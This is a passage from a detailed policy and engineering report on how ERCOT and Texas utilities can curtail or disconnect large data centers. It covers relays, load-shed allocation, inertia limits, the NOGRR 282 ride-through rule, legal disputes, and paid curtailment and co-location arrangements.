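Some industrial customers disconnect before the compulsory stages begin, because they sell this response as a reserve. Their relays trip at 59.7 Hz or higher, according to *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026).

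ERCOT surveys utilities every year to check the compulsory program. The 2026 survey, announced in ERCOT's *Annual Under-Frequency Load Shedding (UFLS) survey of Transmission Operators* (2026), measured the share of load that relays covered at a single hour, 11 a.m. on May 6. That share could be different on a winter night.

An under-frequency relay also can't respond to an emergency inside the data center that doesn't disturb the grid, because it does nothing while the grid's frequency stays at 60 Hz.

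### Instructions to the customer

ERCOT can also send an electronic instruction to a data center's qualified scheduling entity, the company that represents it in the market. The scheduling entity passes the instruction on, and the site's staff or software reduces demand. Customers in the Emergency Response Service have at most 30 minutes to respond. According to Butler, the same limit will apply to voluntary early curtailment loads once the rule for them takes effect.

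ERCOT is building a program called the Large Load Curtailment Manager to send these instructions. Hartmann and Badri describe how it works. An operator picks a group of large loads and enters the number of megawatts needed, the notice customers will get and the time the curtailment should end. The program then chooses sites from the group in random order and sends the instructions. A separate display compares each site's actual reduction with its target.

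ERCOT planned to release a first version by the end of June 2026, for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Hartmann and Badri list Senate Bill 6's backup clause among its later uses. In September, ERCOT announced an October 6 meeting to discuss draft rules before filing them (*Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments*, 2026). The agenda included how to divide the sites into blocks and in what order to call on them (*SB6 Large Load Curtailment*, ERCOT, 2026).

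An instruction of this kind is gentler than opening a breaker because the site can save its work, shut down some of its computers and keep its cooling running. But the customer has to carry it out, and ERCOT may not know for many minutes whether it has. The display would show if a data center ignored the instruction, and the utility could then open the breakers.

The curtailment program is also designed for short curtailments, so it cancels each one automatically at its end time. This is sensible in a power shortage, but someone who wanted a data center to stay off would have to choose the end time carefully or extend it.

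### Dividing 1,000 MW among the utilities

The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires each utility's share of a load-shed order to be based on past seasonal peak demand. ERCOT publishes separate summer and winter tables, and the latest summer table took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ERCOT's *Posting of Summer Load Shed Tables* (2026). The summer shares are based on the highest 15-minute peak of the previous June to September.

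Suppose ERCOT orders utilities to shed 1,000 MW of load, and one utility's share is 36 percent (a figure invented for this example), so it must shed 360 MW. It can choose from a data center campus drawing 300 MW and neighborhood circuits drawing 6 MW each.

If the utility disconnects the campus by opening a handful of breakers at the site, it still has to cut 60 MW elsewhere, which takes 10 neighborhood circuits. At ERCOT's figure of 250 homes per megawatt, that is about 15,000 homes. If it leaves the campus connected, it has to cut 60 circuits, or about 90,000 homes, which is 75,000 more.

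In a smaller emergency, disconnecting the whole campus could cut too much power. If ERCOT orders only 500 MW of cuts, the utility must cut 180 MW, which is 120 MW less than the campus uses. If two separate lines each supply half of the campus, the utility could open one to cut 150 MW and get the other 30 MW from five neighborhood circuits. If there is time, it could instead ask the campus to reduce its demand by exactly 180 MW. Partial curtailment is more useful to a grid operator in cases like this, but it leaves much of the site running.

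Opening a campus's breakers frees only the power it is drawing from the grid at that moment, which may be less than its connection allows. For example, if a campus with 300 MW of demand has already moved 200 MW to backup generators, disconnecting it frees only the remaining 100 MW. If several utilities disconnect large campuses at the same instant, the sudden loss of gigawatts of demand can destabilize the grid.

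The shares are based on the previous year's peaks, so they lag behind new construction. A 300 MW campus that opened in early 2026 doesn't raise its utility's summer share until the 2027 table. Until then, the utility can disconnect the campus to meet an obligation that was calculated without its load, which makes the campus especially attractive to cut.

### How the site is reconnected

Once ERCOT authorizes reconnection, a utility operator can close the breakers through SCADA in seconds, but the utility will want to speak to the site first. The data center may need to open its own breakers and bring its transformers, cooling and computers back in stages, because a large site that returns all at once can cause another dip in frequency. For voluntary early curtailment loads, ERCOT's pending rule would limit the return to 20 percent per minute, so a complete restart would take at least five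 minutes. A person has to restore any circuits that an under-frequency relay has tripped, because ERCOT doesn't currently use automatic restoration.

A data center can get its power back while the emergency continues. After under-frequency relays have tripped, utilities may rotate the outage among customers, as long as the total load shed does not fall without ERCOT's approval. ERCOT's rules for manual shedding also encourage utilities, where they judge it appropriate, to restore load they can switch remotely once crews have had time to replace it by cutting circuits that can't be switched remotely. ERCOT wants the remotely switched load available in case it has to give another urgent order. A data center with remotely operated breakers could therefore be among the first sites to come back.

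A utility that wanted to keep a site disconnected would need more than a SCADA command, because another command could reverse it. Its crews could do what they already do to protect people who work on lines, which is to go to the substation, open a second switch that leaves a visible gap in the circuit, and lock it open. Someone would then have to go there in person to restore the supply.

### Could someone else operate the switch?

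The control system that lets a utility disconnect a data center could also let an intruder do so. On December 23, 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies to open breakers at dozens of substations. They had broken into the companies' networks months earlier. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to about six hours. The attackers also damaged equipment that the companies used to send remote commands, so crews went to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored power the same day, but the companies had reduced remote control for a long time afterwards.

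The Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria had warned about remote switches five years earlier in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Utilities were beginning to install smart meters in homes by the million, many with a switch for cutting off the supply remotely. Attackers who wanted to black out a country had previously needed to damage well-defended power plants or transmission lines, but Anderson and Fuloria argued that taking control of the meters would be easier. They suggested safeguards such as requiring more than one party to approve a command, limiting how many customers a utility could disconnect in a given time, and letting people override the switch locally.

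The argument applies differently to data centers, because there are far fewer of them than homes and their breakers sit in substations that utilities already guard. But each one is so large that an attacker would need to reach only a few. Ten 300 MW campuses add up to 3,000 MW. That is close to the threshold in ERCOT (2026), which requires limits on new connections that could cause a loss of more than 3,200 MW of load.

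NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are the main cybersecurity rules for the US high-voltage grid, including the Texas grid. They require utilities to restrict access to important control systems, check the backgrounds of staff with access, use more than a password for remote logins at the more important sites, and plan for recovery after an attack. The rules are stricter for systems that could do more damage. For example, a system that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of demand under a required load-shedding program falls into at least the middle of three categories.

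The standards may not cover the equipment on a data center's own line, even where they cover the control room that operates it. They generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, and NERC's definition of the high-voltage grid leaves out some lines that serve only customers and connect to the network at a single point. NERC's rule on protecting operating data sent between control rooms also doesn't cover spoken communication, and ERCOT still gives most of its orders by telephone.

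In Texas, the division of labor between ERCOT and the utilities provides some further protection. ERCOT can't open a utility's breakers, so an intruder in ERCOT's systems would have to trick the utility's operators into doing it. An intruder in the utility's own control system wouldn't need to, because the equipment doesn't check whether ERCOT has given an order.

An attacker could also block a legitimate command to disconnect in an emergency. The best answer is to have trained people who can reach the substation and work the breakers by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did. Some of Anderson and Fuloria's safeguards could hinder an emergency stop. A second approval takes time, a limit on the rate of disconnections would slow an attempt to shut down many data centers at once, and a local override would let the site's own staff turn the power back on.

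## How much data center load can a grid lose at once?

ERCOT's current limit on demand lost in a single event is 3,200 MW. Its engineers think a larger loss could make the grid's frequency unstable. Utilities cut 20,000 MW in February 2021, but the grid was short of power then. Disconnecting many data centers while supply matched demand would suddenly leave power plants producing far more than customers were using.

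### Why losing demand is dangerous

A surplus of power pushes the grid's frequency up, and protective equipment disconnects generators that run too fast. If too many disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage, the frequency starts to fall, and the grid can black out.

Voltage can rise too. A line that carries a heavy current loses some voltage, and utilities install equipment to make up for it. When a large data center suddenly stops drawing current, the loss shrinks but the correction stays in place for a while, so the voltage nearby can go too high. This may trip sensitive equipment, including other data centers. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place, so the effect also depends on where the demand was lost.

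Losing a large customer can also overload the lines out of a region that produces more power than it uses, because the power that customer was using has to leave over the same lines. *Engaging with Large Loads*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, explains that ERCOT has lowered the limits on some groups of lines to leave room for this extra power. The lower limits force power plants behind those lines to produce less, even on days when no data center trips.

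### The first second

How fast the frequency rises at first depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold, which engineers call the grid's inertia. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains that this depends on the number and size of the machines connected at the time. The formula is:

Rate of change (Hz per second) = lost megawatts × 60 ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy in megawatt-seconds)

The 60 is the grid's normal frequency. The 2 is there because a spinning machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so adding 1 percent to its energy adds about half a percent to its speed.

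ERCOT's planning studies for a future grid assume about 201,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia in the base case, which represents 2030 or 2031 (ERCOT, 2025), and about 174,000 in a lower-inertia case (Kang, 2026, *Status Update*). If the base case is rounded to 200,000, losing 1,500 MW of load would initially raise the grid's frequency by 1,500 × 60 ÷ 400,000, or 0.225 Hz per second. Data centers in Northern Virginia dropped about 1,500 MW in July 2024. Losing 5,000 MW would raise the frequency by 0.75 Hz per second.

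| Sudden loss | Rate at 200,000 MW·s | Rate at 174,000 MW·s | Time to reach 60.4 Hz at 200,000 MW·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW | 0.225 Hz per second | 0.26 Hz per second | 1.8 seconds |
| 3,200 MW | 0.48 Hz per second | 0.55 Hz per second | 0.8 seconds |
| 5,000 MW | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.86 Hz per second | 0.5 seconds |

The last column uses 60.4 Hz because ERCOT treats it as the ceiling in its studies, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary*. It also assumes that nothing slows the rise in frequency, but power plants and batteries begin to reduce their output within seconds, so the formula describes only the start of the event. Still, no control room operator could react to a 5,000 MW loss in half a second, so automatic equipment would have to contain it.

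An event in West Texas gives a rough check of the formula. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that early on December 7, 2022, several related faults (short circuits) on lines near Odessa caused a loss of about 1,600 MW of load. By the formula, this would raise the frequency by 0.24 Hz in the first second if the grid held 200,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency peaked at 60.235 Hz, so other controls stopped the rise at about 0.24 Hz. Two generators tripped, and the frequency took twelve and a half minutes to return to 60 Hz.

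### Where the 3,200 MW limit comes from

ERCOT's studies in 2025 used a lower limit of 2,600 MW. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that its engineers chose the conditions for the original analysis by looking at inertia and at how much the connected plants and batteries could reduce their output when the frequency rose. They used the conditions at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, which combined moderate inertia with the least room to reduce output that they had found in the grid's records. The lowest inertia did not give the worst case, because inertia tends to be low when there is a lot of wind and solar power, and those plants can cut their output. The engineers assumed that the lost load stayed off.

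The limit therefore applies to a bad night, and the grid could lose more at many other times. ERCOT said in 2025 that it was extending the analysis to more recent conditions and other combinations of inertia and reserves. By May 2026 it was using a limit of 3,200 MW. Neither its June market notice nor *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides, explains the increase. New batteries are a plausible reason. Batteries provided only 582 MW of the room to reduce output in the 2024 case, and Texas has added many more since.

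Huang's slides propose writing the 3,200 MW limit into ERCOT's planning rules. In June 2026 the proposal was still before an ERCOT committee. The limit would apply to the total load lost after a single failure, including one that occurs while other equipment is already out of service. If a study found a larger possible loss, ERCOT and the utilities would first look for a transmission fix costing under $200 million. If they found none, they could limit how much new load may connect or restrict how much power the sites use in daily operation.

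A stricter limit already applies to load that loses power when the utility's own equipment disconnects a faulty line. Under a rule ERCOT approved in May 2025, new large projects must not connect in a way that lets one such failure cut off more than 1,000 MW. Projects that submitted their connection studies before June 2025 are exempt.

ERCOT has also considered whether it could make the grid tolerate larger losses. According to Huang, transmission upgrades would reduce the risk but not remove it, and paying power plants or batteries to cut their output very quickly would not be effective. The remaining option is to address the problem at the data centers, which tend to disconnect when the grid needs them to stay on.

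### Why data centers trip together

When lightning or a broken part causes a short circuit on a high-voltage line, the voltage dips over a wide area until breakers isolate the line, which normally takes four to seven cycles, or about a tenth of a second. Most factories keep running through the dip. A data center's power supplies are much more sensitive, and its protective equipment may switch the computers to batteries within milliseconds and then to backup generators. Every data center in the area can react to the same dip, so one short circuit may remove several sites from the grid even though their own lines are undamaged.

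ERCOT (2024) recorded 19 of these events between November 2023 and November 2024, all at cryptocurrency mines in three areas:

| Area | Events | Sites involved | Approved demand of those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Texas | 8 | 4 | 890 MW |
| West Texas, near McCamey | 7 | 5 | 410 MW |
| Far West Texas | 4 | 3 | 345 MW |

The Miami Herald reported that at least 26 such losses had occurred from 2023 to May 2026, at data centers as well as mines. They were small enough for the grid to absorb. As of July 2025, the largest loss ERCOT had observed from this kind of load was 432 MW, at sites that had been drawing about 800 MW. The Odessa loss was much bigger, but the fault lasted unusually long, and oil and gas facilities made up more of the lost demand than computing sites did.

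ERCOT said the losses were small partly because the most severe kind of fault, a short circuit across all three of a line's conductors, had not recently happened on the 345-kilovolt network near a large cluster of these sites. In 2025, its studies found that such a fault at certain locations could cause the loss of 1,500 to 2,500 MW of load in West Texas if every site there was running at its full approved demand.

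By May 2026 the simulated losses had more than doubled. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, modeled about 20,000 MW of large loads and simulated three-phase faults at 147 points on the network. In every case the breakers isolated the fault in the normal time. Four groups of sites could each lose far more than the limit:

| Group | Region | Approved demand | Simulated loss |
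|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North and North Central Texas | 6,684 MW | 5,957 MW |
| 2 | North and North Central Texas | 6,510 MW | 5,791 MW |
| 3 | West Texas | 5,760 MW | 5,438 MW |
| 4 | West Texas | 6,141 MW | 5,914 MW |

The groups' approved demand adds up to more than the study's total, so the groups must overlap and the four losses can't be added together. The simulations also assumed that every site was drawing its full approved demand, although each group was actually using less than 3,200 MW at the time. The simulated loss from any one group is more than the sum of the individual peaks of all ERCOT's approved large loads in July 2026. The simulations are best read as a warning about what would happen if the sites grew to their approved size without better equipment.

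ERCOT has been tracking each group's consumption and preparing plans with the utilities, according to Cheng and Huang's *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (2026). It may impose an operating limit on a group that looks likely to exceed 3,200 MW, according to its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). Cheng's preliminary method for setting the limit also accounts for a site that loses its line in the same fault. If an 800 MW data center could lose its supply that way, the vulnerable sites around it could draw only 2,400 MW in total.

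### The ride-through rule, NOGRR 282

The longer-term remedy is to make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. On July 9, 2026, the PUCT approved a rule requiring this, Nodal Operating Guide Revision Request (NOGRR) 282, which took effect on August 1. ERCOT developed it alongside a related change to its market protocols, NPRR 1308. Gravois (2026), an ERCOT engineer, justifies both by the risk that trips will grow as more data centers connect.

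The rule covers "large computational loads", which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. An earlier proposal used the term "large electronic load" for sites that use more than 75 MW, at least half of it for computing, according to Electricity Forum's *ERCOT Concerns tied to Crypto Mining*.

Sites that were already running, or that had ERCOT's written approval to draw power, by November 14, 2025, are exempt. The full rule, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), also exempts some sites that were still being built, which press accounts tend to leave out. For such a site to qualify, the developer must have signed its connection agreements and provided the funding, the utility must have received notice to start construction, and ERCOT must have approved the site's connection study, all by the same date. A site that did not need that study can still qualify with ERCOT's approval if it starts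 drawing power by the end of 2026. A site loses its exemption if it later makes a change large enough to require a new connection study.

Huang says the exemptions cover most existing computing sites and most of those planned for the near term. The rule will therefore at first have little effect on the four groups in Cheng's simulations, whose sites all fail to meet its voltage requirements.

A covered site must stay connected for at least these times:

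| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Continuously |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Even the shortest of these times, 0.15 seconds, is nine cycles, which is longer than breakers normally take to isolate a fault. A site that meets the requirements should therefore stay connected through an ordinary fault, even one close enough to take away most of its voltage. Its computers can briefly use less power in a deep dip, but the site must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. In Kang's tests, the grid performed well whether sites returned within one second or within two. Sites that complete their connection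 requirements after January 1, 2028, must either keep drawing some power in dips down to 50 percent of normal voltage or switch back to the grid within half a second.

The site must stay connected as long as the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. Between 57.5 and 58.8 Hz, or between 61.2 and 63 Hz, it must stay connected for at least 299 seconds. Outside those ranges it may disconnect. The rule also bars sites from switching to backup generators just because they have counted several voltage dips in a short time. If a site's equipment can't avoid this, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

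If a site fails to ride through a disturbance as required, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and report it. The owner then has another 90 days to submit a plan to fix the problem, and 180 days to carry it out once ERCOT approves. The process can take about a year, and ERCOT can allow longer.

If continued operation poses an "imminent risk to local or system reliability", ERCOT can require the site to disconnect without waiting, and to stay disconnected until the owner has shown, to ERCOT's satisfaction, that the site can comply. This is unusually close to an emergency stop for a particular data center, because the disconnection has no fixed end date and the owner has to justify reconnecting.

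But ERCOT can use this power only after a ride-through failure at a covered site, and only if the risk is to the electricity system. As with Senate Bill 6's backup clause, the owner could keep the computers running on backup generators. Two days after the rule took effect, ERCOT also stopped approving large data centers to draw power, so there may still be few covered sites operating.

### Can ERCOT regulate its customers' customers?

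Data centers usually buy their electricity as retail customers, and ERCOT's rules have mostly governed the utilities, power plants and traders in its market. But NOGRR 282 begins with what "a Customer" must do, and several groups argued that ERCOT had no authority to write such a rule.

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (TIEC), which represents large industrial electricity users, asked ERCOT in March 2026 to replace the requirements on customers with a power to request information from utilities. TIEC later proposed changing "requirements" to "guidance". Texas Blockchain Council's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) made the legal argument in more detail. Section 39.151(j) of the Texas Utilities Code lists the kinds of company that must follow ERCOT's rules, and the council argued that retail customers are not among them.

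ERCOT relied on a broader part of the same section. The PUCT has designated ERCOT as the independent organization responsible for the grid's reliability, and in *NOGRR Comments* (2026), filed in April, ERCOT argued that this responsibility includes the power to set ride-through standards. It also argued that the rule was not retroactive because it applies only to future operation and no customer could reasonably expect never to face reliability standards.

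In its comments, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, disputed ERCOT's assumption that data centers could already meet the voltage requirements. It asked for looser limits and a later exemption date, first proposing January 1, 2027, and then June 30, 2026. ERCOT kept November 14, 2025. Jessi Goostree, the blockchain council's director, put the cost of complying at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). At that rate, complying would cost a 300 MW site $150 million to $300 million.

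Data centers and industrial users also disputed the PUCT's own authority over retail customers, Webb reports. Floyd Walker of the PUCT's staff replied in a memo to the commissioners that regulating a data center's infrastructure is different from regulating the data center. He compared the rule to home wiring regulations, which affect homeowners but nobody would describe as regulating them. The commissioners approved the rule 5 to 0.

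Walker's comparison shows that technical standards for customers' equipment are not unusual, but it is less convincing as an answer to the legal objection. A wiring code binds homeowners because a law authorizes a public body to adopt it, and the dispute was about whether Texas law gives ERCOT that authority. The ERCOT rule is also addressed directly to customers, so it is harder to argue that the rule regulates only equipment.

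TIEC filed a motion to intervene at the PUCT the day before the vote. Its lawyer, Katie Coleman, told Webb afterwards that the rule would not affect TIEC's members but set a "dangerous precedent", and that they would plan to sue if ERCOT imposed requirements that did affect them. Webb's July 10 article describes litigation over the rule as possible.

If a court sided with the industry groups, ERCOT could lose its power to order a customer to disconnect under NOGRR 282. It could still order utilities to shed load, because that authority doesn't depend on regulating retail customers. The curtailment clause in Senate Bill 6 also works through the utilities. An order through a utility is therefore on firmer legal ground than one ERCOT gives directly to a data center.

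### Disconnecting many data centers safely

The 3,200 MW limit covers everything the grid loses at about the same moment. Disconnecting exactly 3,200 MW would leave no room for an unrelated fault, or for other data centers that trip because the voltage changed, so a sensible first step would be much smaller. ERCOT already designs new connections so that one line failure can't cut off more than 1,000 MW, and that is a reasonable upper bound for each step. Three 300 MW campuses would fit within it. Steps might need to be smaller in a weak part of the network because of local voltage or overloaded lines.

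In July 2026, the individual peaks of all approved large loads in Texas added up to 4,370 MW, so disconnecting them all at once could have exceeded the limit by more than a third. ERCOT could have stayed within the limit by disconnecting them in five steps of under 900 MW each. Between steps, power plants would reduce their output and batteries could start charging, which would bring supply and demand back into balance. The grid needed twelve and a half minutes to recover from the Odessa event. If ERCOT waited that long between steps, all five would take about 50 minutes, but a planned disconnection could go faster because ERCOT could order plants to reduce output before each step.

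The utilities would also have to coordinate. If four of them each disconnected 1,000 MW at the same moment, the grid would lose 4,000 MW, even though each utility's step was modest. ERCOT monitors the whole grid, so it would have to tell each utility when to disconnect load as well as how much.

If the data centers cooperated, they could reduce their demand gradually at ERCOT's request, and the utilities could open the breakers once the sites were drawing very little power. Cutting 4,370 MW over 30 minutes would lower demand by about 146 MW per minute, and power plants and batteries routinely follow changes of that size as demand and solar output rise and fall. If the sites refused, the utilities could still disconnect them a few at a time.

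Disconnecting data centers in stages takes longer as their total load grows. Disconnecting 30,000 MW in steps of 1,000 MW, five minutes apart, would take almost two and a half hours, and ERCOT would need to turn down 30,000 MW of generation to match. Going too fast could black out the grid, cutting power to homes and hospitals while data centers with backup generators kept running.

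## How do curtailment contracts differ from compulsory disconnection?

Under a curtailment contract, a data center's owner agrees in advance to draw less power from the grid when ERCOT or the utility asks. The owner gets money or an earlier connection in return, and the site's own staff or software makes the reduction. In firm load shed, the utility opens the breakers whether or not the owner agrees, and nobody pays the owner for the interruption.

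Texas also has an arrangement that falls between the two. When a new data center locates beside an existing power plant, the PUCT can make curtailment a condition of approving the project, and it has done so without payment. The table compares firm load shed with ERCOT's Emergency Response Service, the proposed Large Load Demand Management Service (LLDMS) and a July 2026 PUCT order for a data center beside a wind farm.

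| | Firm load shed | Emergency Response Service | LLDMS, as proposed | July 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | ERCOT, but the utility picks the customers | ERCOT | ERCOT | ERCOT |
| Notice | None guaranteed | 10 or 30 minutes | 24 hours | 30 minutes to comply, after 60 minutes' warning "when practicable" |
| Duration | Until ERCOT authorizes reconnection, unless the utility rotates the outage | Until ERCOT ends the call or the contracted hours run out | Hours, during extreme weather | Until ERCOT lets the site resume |
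| Payment | None | Yes | Up to $5,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) | None |
| If the site does not cooperate | The utility can disconnect it anyway | Lower payment and possible suspension | Lost payment, and whatever else the final rule sets | Disconnection by breaker |
| Can it use its own generators? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Compliance with all four depends on how much power the site draws from the grid, so an owner with enough generators can comply without slowing any computers.

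### ERCOT's older paid services

ERCOT was paying large customers to be interruptible long before anyone built AI data centers. Factories and, more recently, cryptocurrency mines sell it reserves much as power plants do, because cutting 50 MW of demand helps a grid that is short of power as much as adding 50 MW of supply. The services differ mainly in how quickly the customer has to respond:

| Service | What triggers the reduction | Time to respond |
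|---|---|---|
| Fast frequency response | Frequency falls to 59.85 Hz | A quarter of a second |
| Responsive reserve from interruptible customers | Frequency falls to 59.7 Hz, or ERCOT gives an instruction | Half a second by relay, or 10 minutes by instruction |
| Contingency reserve | ERCOT gives an instruction | 10 minutes |
| Emergency Response Service | ERCOT gives an instruction | 10 or 30 minutes |
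| Non-Spin | ERCOT gives an instruction | 30 minutes |

The fastest services depend on a relay at the customer's site, and the slower ones on an instruction through its scheduling entity.

ERCOT pays customers to be ready to cut their power use, including in the many hours when no cut is needed. A factory that offers 50 MW of reserve for a full day at $10 per megawatt per hour earns $12,000 even if ERCOT never calls on it. ERCOT checks meter data after each call, and a customer that repeatedly fails to make the promised cut can lose its place in the program.

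These payments can be large. Riot Platforms, which runs a bitcoin mine in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power and demand response credits for August 2023, more than the bitcoin it mined that month was worth. Most of the money came from reselling electricity Riot had bought in advance at a fixed price, and about $7.4 million came from demand response programs.

A customer that sells reserves today can decide not to sell any tomorrow, and Emergency Response Service contracts last only a few months. ERCOT can call on only the megawatts it has bought for a given hour, and it has to use compulsory powers to cut more.

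### The Large Load Demand Management Service

Senate Bill 6 adds a paid service specifically for large loads. According to slides by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), ERCOT would buy demand reductions competitively from sites of 75 MW or more and use them when it anticipates an emergency. Under the PUCT's proposed rule, §25.521(b)–(i), ERCOT could use the service only in extreme weather and would have to give 24 hours' notice. Offers could not exceed $5,000 per MWh, 25 percent of the payment would be for availability, and ERCOT could spend up to $54 million a year. It is unclear whether the PUCT has adopted these terms, so the final numbers may differ.

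A day's notice gives an AI data center's operators time to save the state of a long training run, move urgent work to another site and bring in extra staff before the reduction begins. A day's notice is also practical for winter storms, which forecasters can often see coming several days ahead. But it doesn't work when several power plants fail without warning, because ERCOT may then have only minutes to act.

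The budget limits how much the service can do. At the price cap, $54 million buys:

$54,000,000 ÷ $5,000 per MWh = 10,800 MWh

That is 1,080 MW for ten hours, or 2,160 MW for five. By ERCOT's figure of 250 homes per megawatt, 1,080 MW is the peak demand of 270,000 homes, so the service could noticeably shorten a rotating blackout on one bad evening. A repeat of February 2021 would exhaust it, because 10,800 MWh spread over 70 hours is about 154 MW, and utilities then had to cut 20,000 MW at the worst point. If offers came in at $2,500 per MWh, the budget would buy twice as much.

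The availability payment matters because ERCOT would have to decide a day ahead, using a forecast that could be wrong. If ERCOT pays a site a quarter of its offer for standing by without being called, the site earns at most $1,250 per MWh. A false alarm would then cost ERCOT a quarter as much as a real event, and the whole budget would cover 43,200 MWh of standby at that maximum rate.

The service excludes sites that already cut their use when electricity is expensive and sites that take part in another reliability or ancillary service, probably to avoid paying for reductions that would happen anyway. ERCOT's wholesale price can reach $5,000 per MWh in a shortage, and a bitcoin mine that pays the wholesale price would have switched off long before the price got that high. The exclusions leave fewer possible sellers, but AI data centers may be well placed to take part because their computing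 is usually worth too much to stop over an ordinary rise in the price of power.

If one megawatt supports 600 AI chips, including their cooling, and each chip rents for $3 an hour, a data center earns $1,800 per MWh. The maximum payment of $5,000 per MWh would more than cover that lost rent, though perhaps not any penalties the owner owes to its customers. Running diesel generators would be much cheaper than stopping, because they burn roughly 70 gallons per MWh, which costs $280 at $4 a gallon. If the final rule accepts generators and the site's air permit allows them to run, the lowest offers will tend to come from data centers that plan to keep computing on generator power.

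Sites that sell reductions through the LLDMS can still be subject to Senate Bill 6's compulsory backup clause. A data center could therefore be paid for a reduction it planned a day ahead, then be instructed later in the same storm to make a further reduction without pay.

### Earlier connection in return for curtailment

For many developers, getting power a few years sooner is worth more than any of these payments. The Batch Zero process, which the PUCT approved on June 18, 2026, gives them a way to connect sooner. According to the American Public Power Association, large customers can connect this way if they accept that ERCOT may reduce their demand when nearby transmission lines reach their limits. GridLab's *The Texas Flex* (2026) describes this as an adaptation of "connect and manage", the approach ERCOT uses for power plants. ERCOT lets a plant connect before all the lines it might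 need have been upgraded, and limits the plant's output when the existing lines are full.

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW at a place where the lines can deliver only 200 MW on the hottest afternoons. Ordinarily, it would have to wait for new lines or build a smaller site. If it accepts curtailment, it can draw 300 MW most of the time and drop to 200 MW when the lines reach their limit. If it has to do this for 100 hours a year, it gives up 10,000 MWh, or 0.4 percent of the about 2.6 million MWh it would otherwise use.

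This kind of curtailment depends on conditions on particular lines. ERCOT might curtail the site when Texas as a whole has plenty of power, and might have no reason to use the arrangement in a statewide shortage if the local lines have spare capacity. The site also has to reduce its power use only as much as the lines require, which in this example leaves two-thirds of it running.

Developers can also generate their own power. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, an article by the law firm White & Case, mentions a Batch Zero option that puts a firm cap on a site's net draw from the grid. A 300 MW data center with 200 MW of its own generation could run at full power under a 100 MW cap. If its generators failed, it would have to reduce its computing to stay under the cap, even if there were no grid emergency.

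Nobody is likely to use either option soon. ERCOT paused Batch Zero in August 2026 for the governor's audit. Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers* reports that ERCOT no longer expects to deliver the study's results by April 9, 2027. Before the pause, ERCOT had planned to publish the transmission plan for the whole batch in fall 2027.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

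A developer can also avoid some of the wait for new lines by building next to a power plant that is already running. Under an arrangement called net metering, the data center takes electricity directly from the plant, and one meter measures the difference between the plant's output and the data center's use. This worried Texas lawmakers because a plant that had been supplying everyone would now supply one customer first.

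Section 39.169 of the Utilities Code, part of Senate Bill 6, requires prior approval for net metering between a new large load and an existing power plant. The text in Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource* applies this to plants that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone generators as of September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal, and the PUCT then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

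During the House debate, Moore reports, the chairman of the State Affairs Committee said the review would not apply where the parties had signed a contract before September 1, 2025. He also said it would not apply to Stargate in Abilene, the first campus of OpenAI's program of very large data centers. A legislator's answer in a debate has less authority than the statute's text, but a court might use it to resolve an ambiguity.

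By November 2026 the PUCT had approved at least three projects, and a fourth was awaiting a decision:

| Data center | Power plant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 265 MW, Armstrong County (Crusoe Load One) | 265.5 MW wind farm | Approved April 2026 |
| 760 MW, Freestone County | 1,099 MW gas plant | Approved May 2026 |
| 260 MW, Armstrong County (Crusoe Load Two) | The same wind farm | Approved July 2026 |
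| Amazon campus | Comanche Peak nuclear plant | Decision due by December 12, 2026 |

The commissioners approved the first project 5 to 0 (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). The Freestone project is probably the one in EnergyTech's *Constellation, Calpine Developing Co-located Gas-Fired Power for Texas Data Center*, which describes a site for the developer CyrusOne in two phases of 380 MW each.

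ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) sets out the conditions for the April and May approvals. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT, the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup generation, and the power plant must return its full output to the grid. ERCOT says it may send the warning, the instruction and the all-clear when there is no grid emergency, and that the reductions may prevent one. Homes and other ordinary customers would then keep their power. This fits the plan in the PUCT's slides for these data centers to curtail before other firm loads.

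### The wind-farm order of July 2026

The third approval, in Docket No. 59220, involved a second AI data center that Crusoe, a data center developer, planned with Google beside the Armstrong County wind farm. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* reports that Crusoe sold this part of the project in March 2026 to Ensign Infrastructure, a company formed in Delaware the previous summer. ERCOT wanted the second data center to curtail completely in an emergency, as the first already had to. Together they would have to give up 525 MW, although the wind farm could produce at most 265.5 MW.

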